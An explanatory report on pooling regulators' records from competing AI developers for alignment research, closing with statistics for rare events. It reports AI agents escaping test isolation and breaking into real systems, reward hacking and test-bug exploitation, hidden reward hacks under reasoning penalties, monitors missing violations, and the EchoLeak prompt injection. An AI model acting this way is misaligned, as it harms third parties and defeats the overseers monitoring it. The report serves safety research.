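# Alignment research on records pooled by regulators from competing AI developers

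## The records AI companies keep and who can see them

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intended. Alignment research studies whether and why systems pursue other aims, and how to prevent it. The problem arises because engineers train large language models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well on some measure, which only approximates what they want. A coding model rewarded for passing tests can learn to tamper with the tests, a behaviour called reward hacking. Researchers also study deception, actions that go beyond the permission a user gave, and models that behave differently when something in their surroundings suggests they are being tested.

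Much of the published evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put a model in an artificial situation and observe what it does. Other evidence accumulates during ordinary work inside developers, the companies that train the most capable models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among them). Staff write up accidents and investigate training runs that go wrong, and monitoring software logs what AI systems do on company servers. Outsiders see little of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. A regulator, meaning a public body with legal power to require records from companies, could in principle demand such material from every developer and study it together.

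### Four kinds of record

The most familiar kind is the incident report, a developer's record of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators would need to find the cause when the system is an agent, meaning one that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a browser or a command line. The core is a timestamped activity log of the instructions the agent received, the web pages or files it read, the reasoning text it wrote before deciding, and the actions it took. Investigators also need the exact version of the model and its surrounding software, and a list of the tools the agent could use. One of the paper's examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The model may have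 mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or identified it correctly and complied anyway. An alignment researcher would treat these as different failures, but the public advisories don't show which one occurred.

Developers hold the full records of incidents, including the logs. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database lack the logs because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions. A few laws now require developers to report severe incidents to an authority. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings. Developers may also delete the logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Researchers who start work a year after an incident may find only a summary.

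An internal-deployment record describes how a developer uses AI systems inside the company, including models it has not released. A useful entry would give the model version, the task, the system's permissions (such as changing production code or starting a training run), the safeguards in force, the number of runs and anything monitoring flagged. The safeguards belong in the entry because companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Tests of the public product are a poor guide to how these models behave. Internal use can also reveal behaviour that testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in an internal model that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

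Outsiders have few ways to learn about companies' internal use of AI, which doesn't generate the user complaints, press coverage and independent research that a public product does. Kwon and Casper read the laws that California and New York passed in 2025 as giving regulators confidential summaries of the risk, but not the evaluation data behind them.

A training-run anomaly is an unplanned event or behaviour during training, such as a misapplied penalty or a model gaming its grading. The closest thing to a template for recording one is the change log that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep for each new model version, which lists the data, feedback and learning methods behind the update and any changes to the surrounding software. A record of an anomaly would also need to include when it began, how staff noticed it, what they did about it, and how the model behaved before and after.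 It should list every change, including those that seemed harmless. After an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, the company said that several changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem together. Only the people who run the training can see these records unless the developer decides to publish them.

The records would also include safety-team findings, which are the results of a developer's own safety research, published or not. Each entry would state the question, the model, the method and the result. Entries would also cover failed methods and experiments that found nothing, which developers are least likely to publish. If four companies try the same technique, it works at only one, and only that company publishes, readers will overrate the technique. Outsiders mostly have to work from public documents. *Decoding Alignment* (2025),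 a survey of the documentation behind six language-model projects, found that developers rarely specify which aim should win when helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness conflict, and that they give little detail on how they filter training data. Developers occasionally show outsiders more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on non-public material from Anthropic for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

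### What makes records comparable

A pooled study is a single analysis of records from several developers, coded to common definitions. A third party can hold all the records, so the developers do not need to see each other's. But entries from different companies must mean the same thing, and at present they often would not.

The first obstacle is that definitions of an AI incident differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares those in use. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" involves harm that has actually happened. The AI Incident Database also accepts near harm. California's law, SB 53, covers some cases with no injury, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The same event could therefore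 count as an incident under SB 53 but not as a serious incident under the AI Act. There is also no agreed rule for whether a fault that recurs a thousand times is one incident or a thousand. The European Commission's reporting template has an "end date" field but doesn't specify whether this is when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment instead of solving the task. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, a more than twentyfold difference from the same set of runs. Two companies that log "cheating" under different rules could report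 results that far apart even if their models behaved identically.

Records also need a denominator, the amount of activity in which an event could have occurred. Thirty incidents in a million agent runs is a lower rate than ten in a hundred thousand, even though the count is higher. Crash data collected by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lack this denominator. Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required competing manufacturers to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving features, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. When it released the first data in 2022, NHTSA warned that the figures "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another".

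The crash data have a second flaw, which mileage figures would not fix. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data learns of more crashes, so it may report more and look more dangerous than one that waits for customers to complain. AI developers also differ in how closely they monitor their systems, so a pooled study would need to estimate each company's detection rate (the share of real events it notices) and reporting rate (the share of noticed events it reports).

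Finally, the records have to cover the same period. Models change within months, and Kwon and Casper expect internal systems to change even faster because no release schedule keeps them at a stable version. If one company's records are from January and another's are from September, any difference between them could come from the companies or from eight months of progress.

### Four positions from which to look

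Each developer can see all of its own records and only the published part of its rivals'.

Outside evaluators see what a developer agrees to show them, which can be a lot. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning text and told it about incidents from internal use. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and tells readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

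An AI safety institute is a government body that tests or studies advanced AI, often without power to compel anything; the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI are the main examples. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, noted that the British and American institutes already had voluntary agreements to test leading developers' models before release, and proposed extending these to data from actual use. They also recognized that such cooperation depends on goodwill, so the companies on the best terms with government may supply the most information. This is a serious bias in a study that compares companies, because the records that would change the result may belong to the least cooperative developer.

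A regulator does not depend on companies' goodwill, but it does have to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials cannot tell which internal systems exist or what those systems do, but need that information to use their powers well. Legal power over a company also does not by itself give a regulator records in a form that a researcher could analyse.

### Testing a model and studying a question

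Most outside access so far has been for evaluation rather than research. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. An evaluator judges a particular model, whereas a researcher tries to answer a question, such as whether penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning leads it to take them without mentioning them. To answer that question, the researcher needs to compare models trained with the penalty and models trained without it. A single developer may train all its models in much the same way, which leaves little to compare.

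METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had run on the same testing software. That is useful to know before release, but it doesn't show which training decision produced the cheating. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can also change the rate.

Testers can compare how several companies' models behave under common conditions without any company records. The UK's AISI, for example, gave internet access to agents built on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. But to explain a difference in behaviour, testers would need to know how each developer trained its model.

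### Need and exclusivity

The usual case for involving regulators rests on two claims that don't depend on each other. The first is that some alignment questions have no good answer without comparable records from several developers. The second is that only a state can bring those records together.

Pooled records could fill gaps in the public evidence. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of AI misbehaviour, coded 18 incidents involving several developers, all from published accounts. They state that their material cannot show how often such behaviour occurs, because it contains only what somebody disclosed. Comparing records between companies could also help with a question in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which asks whether different alignment techniques fail in the same ways. If they do, a second safeguard adds little,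 because it fails whenever the first one does. The paper calls for empirical work on this question, but not for pooled company records.

A developer can test the effect of a training choice without pooled records by training two models that differ only in that choice. One such experiment may reveal more about causes than the untidy records of five companies. Pooled records are more likely to be needed to study events too rare for one company to see often, practices that each company applies uniformly, and failed methods that nobody publishes.

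The claim that only regulators can gather these records from competing developers looks weaker. METR, a nonprofit with no legal powers, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. However, it gained access to each company separately, which falls short of a pooled study. If the other agreements resembled the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, any of the five could keep its private material out of a published comparison. Stein and colleagues favour a leading role for governments, but they say only that governments appear best placed to take it, and they list encouraging voluntary reports among the things a government can do.

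The state's role could also be smaller than the claim suggests. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that developers should release their alignment methods and data at least to independent auditors, who could then compare them. It proposes building on the disclosures to authorities that the EU's AI Act already requires. The law would then compel developers to hand over the records, but people outside government would study them, so the state would have an exclusive role in collecting the records but not in the research.

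## Four alignment studies that need several companies' records

Researchers could use incident reports to study whether the 2026 break-ins by AI agents had common causes, and internal-deployment records to study whether agents with broader permissions overstep more often. Records of training-run anomalies would help them understand how training mistakes affect a model. They could also learn from safety-team findings which methods failed without outsiders hearing about it.

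Three cheaper sources of evidence could replace each study. These are a randomised experiment inside one developer, academic work on open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), and companies' published reports. Only the study of failed methods is clearly better than all three. A single-company experiment would be better than the permissions study, and the studies of incidents and training anomalies are still worth doing, but with a narrower scope.

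### Did the 2026 break-ins have common causes?

In 2026 four developers confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta disclosed a case on 6 August. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, as Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

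All of these cases except the Hugging Face break-in involved the same supplier, Irregular, a security company that tests models before release. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) linked incidents at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to Irregular, and Google's case also came from an Irregular test. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated target. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its staff had invented a name for the target that happened to match a real internet domain, and that the models had internet access by mistake. By 10 August the OECD, an intergovernmental body, had connected three of the four developers in its public incident monitor, under the title *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). Published accounts were enough to identify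 the shared supplier within weeks.

The open connection let the models reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them, since Irregular reports that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. Irregular's explanation is that the models mostly mistook the real internet for part of the exercise. It also says the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the target had weak security and most leading models could easily have exploited it.

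Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July and withdrew it in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company instead blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that a model read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, and searched roughly 481 million transcripts for others.

The mechanism varied even within this one company. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they weren't. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the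 run and also broke into a third party's machine. Someone filling in an incident form with a single box for the cause might write "misconfiguration" for all three.

Researchers on a pooled study who coded causes in August from the companies' own conclusions would have entered "mistaken belief" for behaviour that Anthropic now calls misaligned. They would do better to code from the logs and to note how deeply each company had investigated. They would also need a rule for counting incidents, because none has been agreed. Irregular treats the later disclosures as "the same underlying issue", while Anthropic counts four incidents in seven runs.

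The Hugging Face break-in had a different origin, because the agents themselves got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting goals from one another. The evidence on impossible tasks comes from a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

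Impossible tasks are the best candidate for a cause of overstepping shared by different companies' agents. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible. The UK's AISI says in its *Incident Report* that some of its prompts wrongly led agents to conclude that they could not solve the exercise within its limits. In October, according to the AI Incident Database, agents that Trajectory Labs was testing on an impossible task probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI. But these are all cases in which something went wrong, and agents presumably meet impossible tasks often and usually fail without overstepping. AISI also saw agents overstep when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

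To find out whether impossible tasks raise the risk, researchers would need records of the uneventful runs as well. For every run of an affected test, each developer or its supplier would have to provide the activity log and model version, as for any incident, and also:

- whether the task had a solution, and whether the agent had a working way to give up
- whether the internet was open, and what the prompt told the agent about it
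- which safeguards were off
- how long the run lasted, and whether the agent left the permitted area
- what the agent wrote about whether its target was real and whether it had permission.

The logs have to include the exact prompt, because the prompts differed between tests. None of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt named the permitted networks, according to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), but it didn't tell agents how they could use the open internet.

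Another field should cover earlier warnings and what staff did about them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. One OpenAI team had noticed agents using the message board in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. If other companies' records showed similar gaps, the remedy would be to improve how staff pass on warnings.

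The study would compare the share of runs in which each developer's models left the permitted area in the same test, split by whether the task had a solution. AISI's exercise is a small version of this, with 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and, by implication, accounted for nine of the ten runs in which they occurred. It therefore took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs, against 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

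Even these figures should be interpreted carefully, because the runs affected each other. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and OpenAI says that its model used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. AISI held both companies' logs, so it could trace how one incident contributed to the other.

If all developers' models overstep at about the same rate in the same test, it makes sense to focus on isolating the tests and vetting the suppliers. If the rates differ as much as they did at AISI, it is worth finding out how the company whose models overstep less trains them. If most of the overstepping happens on tasks without a solution, every developer should give its agents a reliable way to stop and reward them for using it.

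A single developer's experiments are better than this study at explaining why a particular model acted as it did. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in its transcript, changed what the model saw, and measured how often it went on to interact with the real company's system. With the transcript unchanged, the rate was about 69%. Adding a registration record showing that the target was an established business left the rate at about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. So the model's behaviour depended on whether it had signs that the attack was forbidden, and hardly at all on further signs that the target was real. A collection of incident reports could not separate these two explanations as clearly.

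Anthropic even studied a rival's incident this way, by building a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face case from what OpenAI had disclosed. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

Experiments of this kind can't establish how often different companies' agents overstep in real conditions. A model that decides its simulated surroundings aren't real is correct, so Anthropic is cautious about its own results. The accidental tests took place in real conditions and involved several companies' models. Comparing how often the models overstepped in those runs is the part of the incident study still worth doing.

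The comparison may not need a regulator. Irregular ran the tests for several customers and could compare the results if they agreed. METR is another candidate, since it has investigated OpenAI's incident and has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's. Legal power matters when a company doesn't want to take part. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reported that Google kept its incidents quiet for months, so a comparison of the published cases in August would have left Google out.

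### Do agents with broader permissions overstep more often?

Some AI agents that developers use internally can only read files, while others can change production systems. If the rate of unauthorised actions per run rises steeply as permissions widen, companies should grant access task by task and withdraw it afterwards. If the rate barely changes, tight permissions limit the damage an agent can do but don't make unauthorised actions much less frequent.

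This looks like a natural use for internal-deployment records, but the definition of an unauthorised action can predetermine the result. If a company counts every action its software refuses, agents with narrow permissions will look worse because more of their actions are refused. Counting only completed harm will instead make agents with broad permissions look worse, because only they can cause it. A fair measure would count attempts to do something the user hadn't asked for or allowed, whether or not the software blocked them.

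Besides the basic entries in an internal-deployment record, each developer would need to supply the permission level on a common scale, the length of each task, and the number of flagged actions that a person had confirmed. It would also need to report its monitors' detection rate, which can vary widely. Anthropic showed the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitors, itself an AI model, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. When the company removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, the same monitor flagged about 50%. Two developers with identical agents could therefore log rates fifty times apart because only one lets its monitor read the reasoning. To correct for this, each would have to plant known violations in its logs and report how many its monitors caught.

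Researchers would compare the same model on the same type of task under narrow and broad permissions within each developer, then check whether the difference has the same direction at all of them. Raw totals would be confounded, because companies probably give the broadest access to the agents they trust most and for the hardest work.

A developer can avoid that problem by randomly giving half of a large class of routine coding tasks narrower permissions, then counting attempted violations in each half. The biggest companies have more than enough activity for this. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026) describes a prototype monitoring system that covered roughly a million coding-agent tasks. If one run in 10,000 contained a violation, half a million runs would contain about 50, enough to detect a doubling under broader permissions. Academics could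 run a smaller version on open-weight agents, which would at least show whether the effect has the same direction in other organisations' models.

Companies should not assign control of production systems at random, so at the highest levels of access the experiment would have to use replicas, where models may behave differently. WinBuzzer reports that Gemini misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of Google DeepMind's simulations, and that this fell to nearly zero as the simulations became more realistic. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, its newest models took severely harmful actions only when they also stated that the environment was fake. Both results suggest that simulations exaggerate the problem. The Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to rely on that, because the model wrongly called its surroundings simulated.

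Logs from real work at the highest permission levels therefore have some value that an experiment can't replace, but the permissions study doesn't justify pooling records from the whole industry. To check whether one company's result holds at another, five companies can run the same experiment to a common protocol and each publish its own result, without sharing their logs. If a regulator had already collected the records for some other purpose, the high-permission runs would be worth studying.

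### What could other companies' training accidents add to Google's?

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this text, or have other models read it, to catch misbehaviour. If training penalises a model for misbehaviour that the text reveals, the model may keep misbehaving but stop writing about it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which this happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts was being applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. The run was small and was not used for any production model. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features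 of the solutions linked to it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 26% rise can be read as a rise in the number of hacks, though only roughly, because the features are indirect signs. On that reading, for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who watched only the vocabulary would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

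Google also had a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, and there mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in the first run. The two runs already amount to a small experiment, so the question is what further accidents would add.

Pooled records could show whether the effect holds for models built differently. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning when instructed to in a test. A model with less of this ability might conceal less under the same pressure, or start concealing later. Other accidents might have happened in much larger runs, or lasted for a different length of time. Most usefully, some developers may have found the error partway through training, corrected it and continued. Their records would then show whether the model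 went back to mentioning its shortcuts.

This study would require each developer to record what share of training episodes the penalty affected, how large it was, and when it started and stopped. Each developer would also record the rate of hacks and the share that were silent, meaning the reasoning didn't mention them, before, during and after the penalty, and the same figures for the closest unaffected run. Staff would have to identify hacks from the solutions rather than the reasoning, because otherwise the silent ones would be missed. Researchers would compare each affected run with its unaffected counterpart at the same company, then check whether longer or stronger penalties are associated with more concealment.

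The answer would help a developer decide what to do when it finds such an error late in a large run. It can return to an earlier saved version of the model and lose the work done since, or correct the error and continue. If the silent share reliably falls back once the penalty stops, continuing is reasonable. If it stays high, the developer should discard the affected version, or at least stop relying on the model's reasoning to warn of problems.

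Still, a deliberate experiment would answer most of this better than a collection of accidents. A developer can deliberately apply the penalty to several small models, at strengths it chooses, then remove it and observe what changes. Academics can do the same with open-weight models. Outsiders can also compare finished products. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often models from several developers justified an answer after the fact instead of reasoning their way to it. The rates ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. Those models are long out of date, but the method required no company records. However, it couldn't connect the differences to anything in the models' training.

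Recent disclosures show how hard it would be to make that connection from pooled training records. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic searched its training runs for a different behaviour, mild forms of biased reasoning, and found no increase. In Mythos 5 the rate fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training. Anthropic's training may discourage bad behaviour more effectively than OpenAI's, or the two companies may have measured different things. A pooled study with common definitions could determine which.

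But Anthropic, with full access to its own records, looked for a root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one. It warns that changes in the mix of training tasks make even its own models hard to compare. Researchers looking for root causes across five companies, each with its own mix, would probably do worse.

The part of the training study worth keeping is a count of how often such accidents happen at full scale and how long they last before anyone notices. This more modest project looks achievable, and no experiment can replace it, because causing accidents on purpose doesn't show how often they happen by mistake. A short form would be enough to collect the data, if it combined a basic anomaly record with the date of discovery and whether the affected model reached the public. If most accidents were discovered only by chance or after release, developers would have good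 reason to check automatically whether any grading process can see a model's reasoning.

### Which safety methods failed without anyone publishing the result?

Publication bias is a systematic difference between the results people publish and the results they get. Suppose that five developers each test a training method that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, a useless method has a one in twenty chance of appearing to work, so the chance that at least one company sees a false success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If only that company publishes, the public record contains one success and no failures.

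The same thing happens to methods that work a little. Suppose a method cuts some kind of misbehaviour by 40% at one company, by 10% at another and not at all at the remaining three. The average reduction is 10%, but if only the first company writes a paper, everyone else will expect 40%.

In academic fields, publication bias mostly favours positive results, because journals prefer them and they help researchers' careers. Among AI developers, the bias could favour either positive or negative results. A company may publicise a safety success to improve its reputation, or keep it secret because a method that makes agents more reliable also makes a better product. Failures may go unpublished because they are embarrassing or because nobody has time to write them up. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the bias by discounting every published result by a standard amount.

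Outsiders usually don't see training decisions like one Anthropic made for Mythos 5. The company had built some training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible to complete, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure and stopping. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazier. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no bigger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it as the final Mythos 5.

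Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. Follow-up work suggested that the tasks weren't a particular cause of the laziness, and that removing them probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In one comparison, the company took a version of the model from midway through training and trained it further with a wider range of such tasks. That version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

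Anthropic might have kept the tasks if pooled records had shown that other developers had tried similar ones without their models becoming lazy. But a pooled list of failures can also spread false negatives, as efficiently as journals spread false positives. If a shared register of failed methods had existed when Anthropic made its choice, it might have recorded that the tasks were dropped because they made the model lazy. Other developers could then have abandoned a method that works.

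So the records would have to show how strong the evidence was. Each entry would need the size of the model, the number of training runs, the measure used, the margin of uncertainty, any side effects, and the date. It would also need the reason the company stopped using the method. Companies drop methods that fail, but they also drop methods that cost too much, aren't ready by a deadline or annoy users, and only failure is a finding about safety.

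Researchers would gather every attempt at the same method, published or not, and compare the average result with the average of the published ones. The difference is the publication bias for that method. The hardest part would be deciding what counts as the same method, since each company builds its own version. People without experience of alignment research would struggle to make that judgment.

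Two kinds of result would change practice. A method with an impressive paper might have failed at three of the four companies that tried it, and developers would then have to stop relying on it when they argue that a model is safe. Or several companies might each have dropped a method on evidence as weak as Anthropic's, in which case the method deserves a proper trial.

The cheaper alternatives to pooling records work less well for this study than for the others. A developer can run a randomised experiment to see whether a method works on its own current model. For methods that are quick to test, this is better than searching old notes, particularly because a technique that failed on a 2024 model may work on a much more capable one. But some methods require a large training run, and repeating four other companies' failures at that scale would be very wasteful. Academics can test published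 methods on open-weight models, which may be the best available check on exaggerated claims, but they can't test methods that nobody has described to them. Public reports don't help either, because the study is meant to fill their gaps.

The failed-methods study therefore does need the companies' records, because the missing results exist nowhere else. Its weakness is that people document abandoned experiments less carefully than successful ones, so a regulator that demanded records of every failure might receive a few lines from an internal chat instead of data. An anonymous survey of safety staff would be a sensible first step. It would not produce reliable effect sizes, but it could identify methods that several companies had tried and dropped, and a regulator could then request detailed records for only those methods. For future work, developers could log each large safety experiment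 when it starts, before anyone knows whether the result will be worth publishing.

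## What the statistics of pooled records can and cannot show

Pooling gives researchers more runs to count, which helps most with events so rare that a single company may never have seen one. The number of companies remains small, however, because only about five developers train the most capable models, and the pooled records still lack any events that a company missed or withheld. A pooled study of a billion runs could therefore still leave it unclear whose agents are safer, or why.

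### What more runs can rule out

Suppose a developer has logged 200,000 agent runs and found no case of an agent switching off its own monitoring. The true rate may still be above zero. If each run independently carries a probability p of the event, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read about operations with no complications.

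For a developer with 200,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the true rate is 15 in a million. If five developers each have that many clean runs, and their true rates are equal, pooling their records lowers the bound to 3 in a million.

The gain from pooling looks larger when expressed as a change in belief. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how probable a clean result, meaning no failures, is under two possible failure rates, one twice the other. With 520 test prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean result is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate, which should hardly change anyone's mind. If an official thinks it equally likely that agents switch off their monitoring once in 100,000 runs or once in 200,000, one developer's 200,000 clean runs would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 27%. A million clean runs from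 five developers would lower it to less than 1%.

Pooling also helps when the event has occurred. A developer that has seen four cases can say only that the expected number was probably between 1 and 10. With twenty cases pooled from five developers, the range is 12 to 31, which is much narrower relative to the number of cases.

The largest developers can get some of this precision alone. Google's prototype monitoring system covered about a million agent tasks, as many as the five imaginary developers have together. Pooling is more useful where each company has few relevant runs. Suppose each of five developers completed ten full-scale training runs in a year without misapplying a penalty. The rule of three is too rough for ten runs. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the accident rate for one developer and about 6% for all five combined.

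These bounds assume that runs are independent, but agent runs often aren't. If a developer's 200,000 runs consist of 1,000 tasks repeated 200 times each, and the agent behaves the same way every time it attempts a given task, the developer has only 1,000 independent observations, and the bound is 3 in 1,000. Runs can also affect one another, as they did in AISI's exercise.

The pooled bound also applies to each developer only if they all have the same rate. Otherwise, it applies only to their average. For example, a rate of 15 in a million at one developer and zero at the other four averages 3 in a million. So five clean records together cannot show that any particular developer is safer than its own record indicates.

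### Why five large samples are still five companies

Statisticians usually deal with unequal rates by using a random-effects model, a standard way to combine medical trials. The model describes the rate measured at developer i as

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average rate among developers of this kind, uᵢ is the gap between that average and developer i's true rate, and eᵢ is the error from counting a limited number of events. The gaps have variance τ² and the counting errors have variance s². If k developers supply equal numbers of runs, the variance of the estimated average is (τ² + s²)/k. More runs from each developer shrink s² towards zero but don't change τ², so the standard error of the average can't fall below τ/√k.

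The table illustrates this for five developers that average 20 unauthorised actions per million runs, with a standard deviation of 10 between their true rates. All rates are per million runs.

| Runs per developer | Counting error in each developer's rate | Standard error of the average | 95% interval for the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 2 to 38 |
| 1 million | 4.5 | 4.9 | 6 to 34 |
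| 100 million | 0.4 | 4.5 | 8 to 32 |

Collecting 500 times as many runs reduces the standard error by less than a third. Ten developers with 200,000 runs each would give the same precision as five with 100 million each, but there are fewer than ten developers.

The intervals are wide partly because researchers have to estimate the spread between developers from the same five companies. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a correction that replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors with one from Student's t-distribution. For five developers that multiplier is 2.78, the value used in the table. Even if researchers knew all five true rates exactly and their standard deviation was 10, the standard deviation among developers in general could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 29. *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis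 of a small number of studies* warns that poor estimates of this spread can make intervals too narrow. For rare events, researchers would do better to model the counts directly. Seide, Röver and Friede (2019) compare this approach with the standard methods in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*.

If a regulator only wants to know last year's average among the five developers, the spread between companies adds no uncertainty, and large logs give a precise answer. But people usually want to apply the result to another company or to next year's models, and then the spread does add uncertainty, even if the five make up most of the industry. In the illustration, the 95% range for a sixth developer's rate would run from zero to about 50 per million. Publishing each developer's rate would be more informative than publishing the average.

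Adding up the companies' totals can give a misleading result, not just an imprecise one. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn drug-safety staff about "crude pooling", which means merging several trials as if they were one. Crude pooling can produce Simpson's paradox, in which the combined data reverse a pattern found in every part. The next table uses invented counts of unauthorised actions at two developers.

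| | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer C | 1 in 100,000 runs | 18 in 900,000 runs |
| Developer D | 90 in 900,000 runs | 20 in 100,000 runs |
| Both | 91 in 1 million runs | 38 in 1 million runs |

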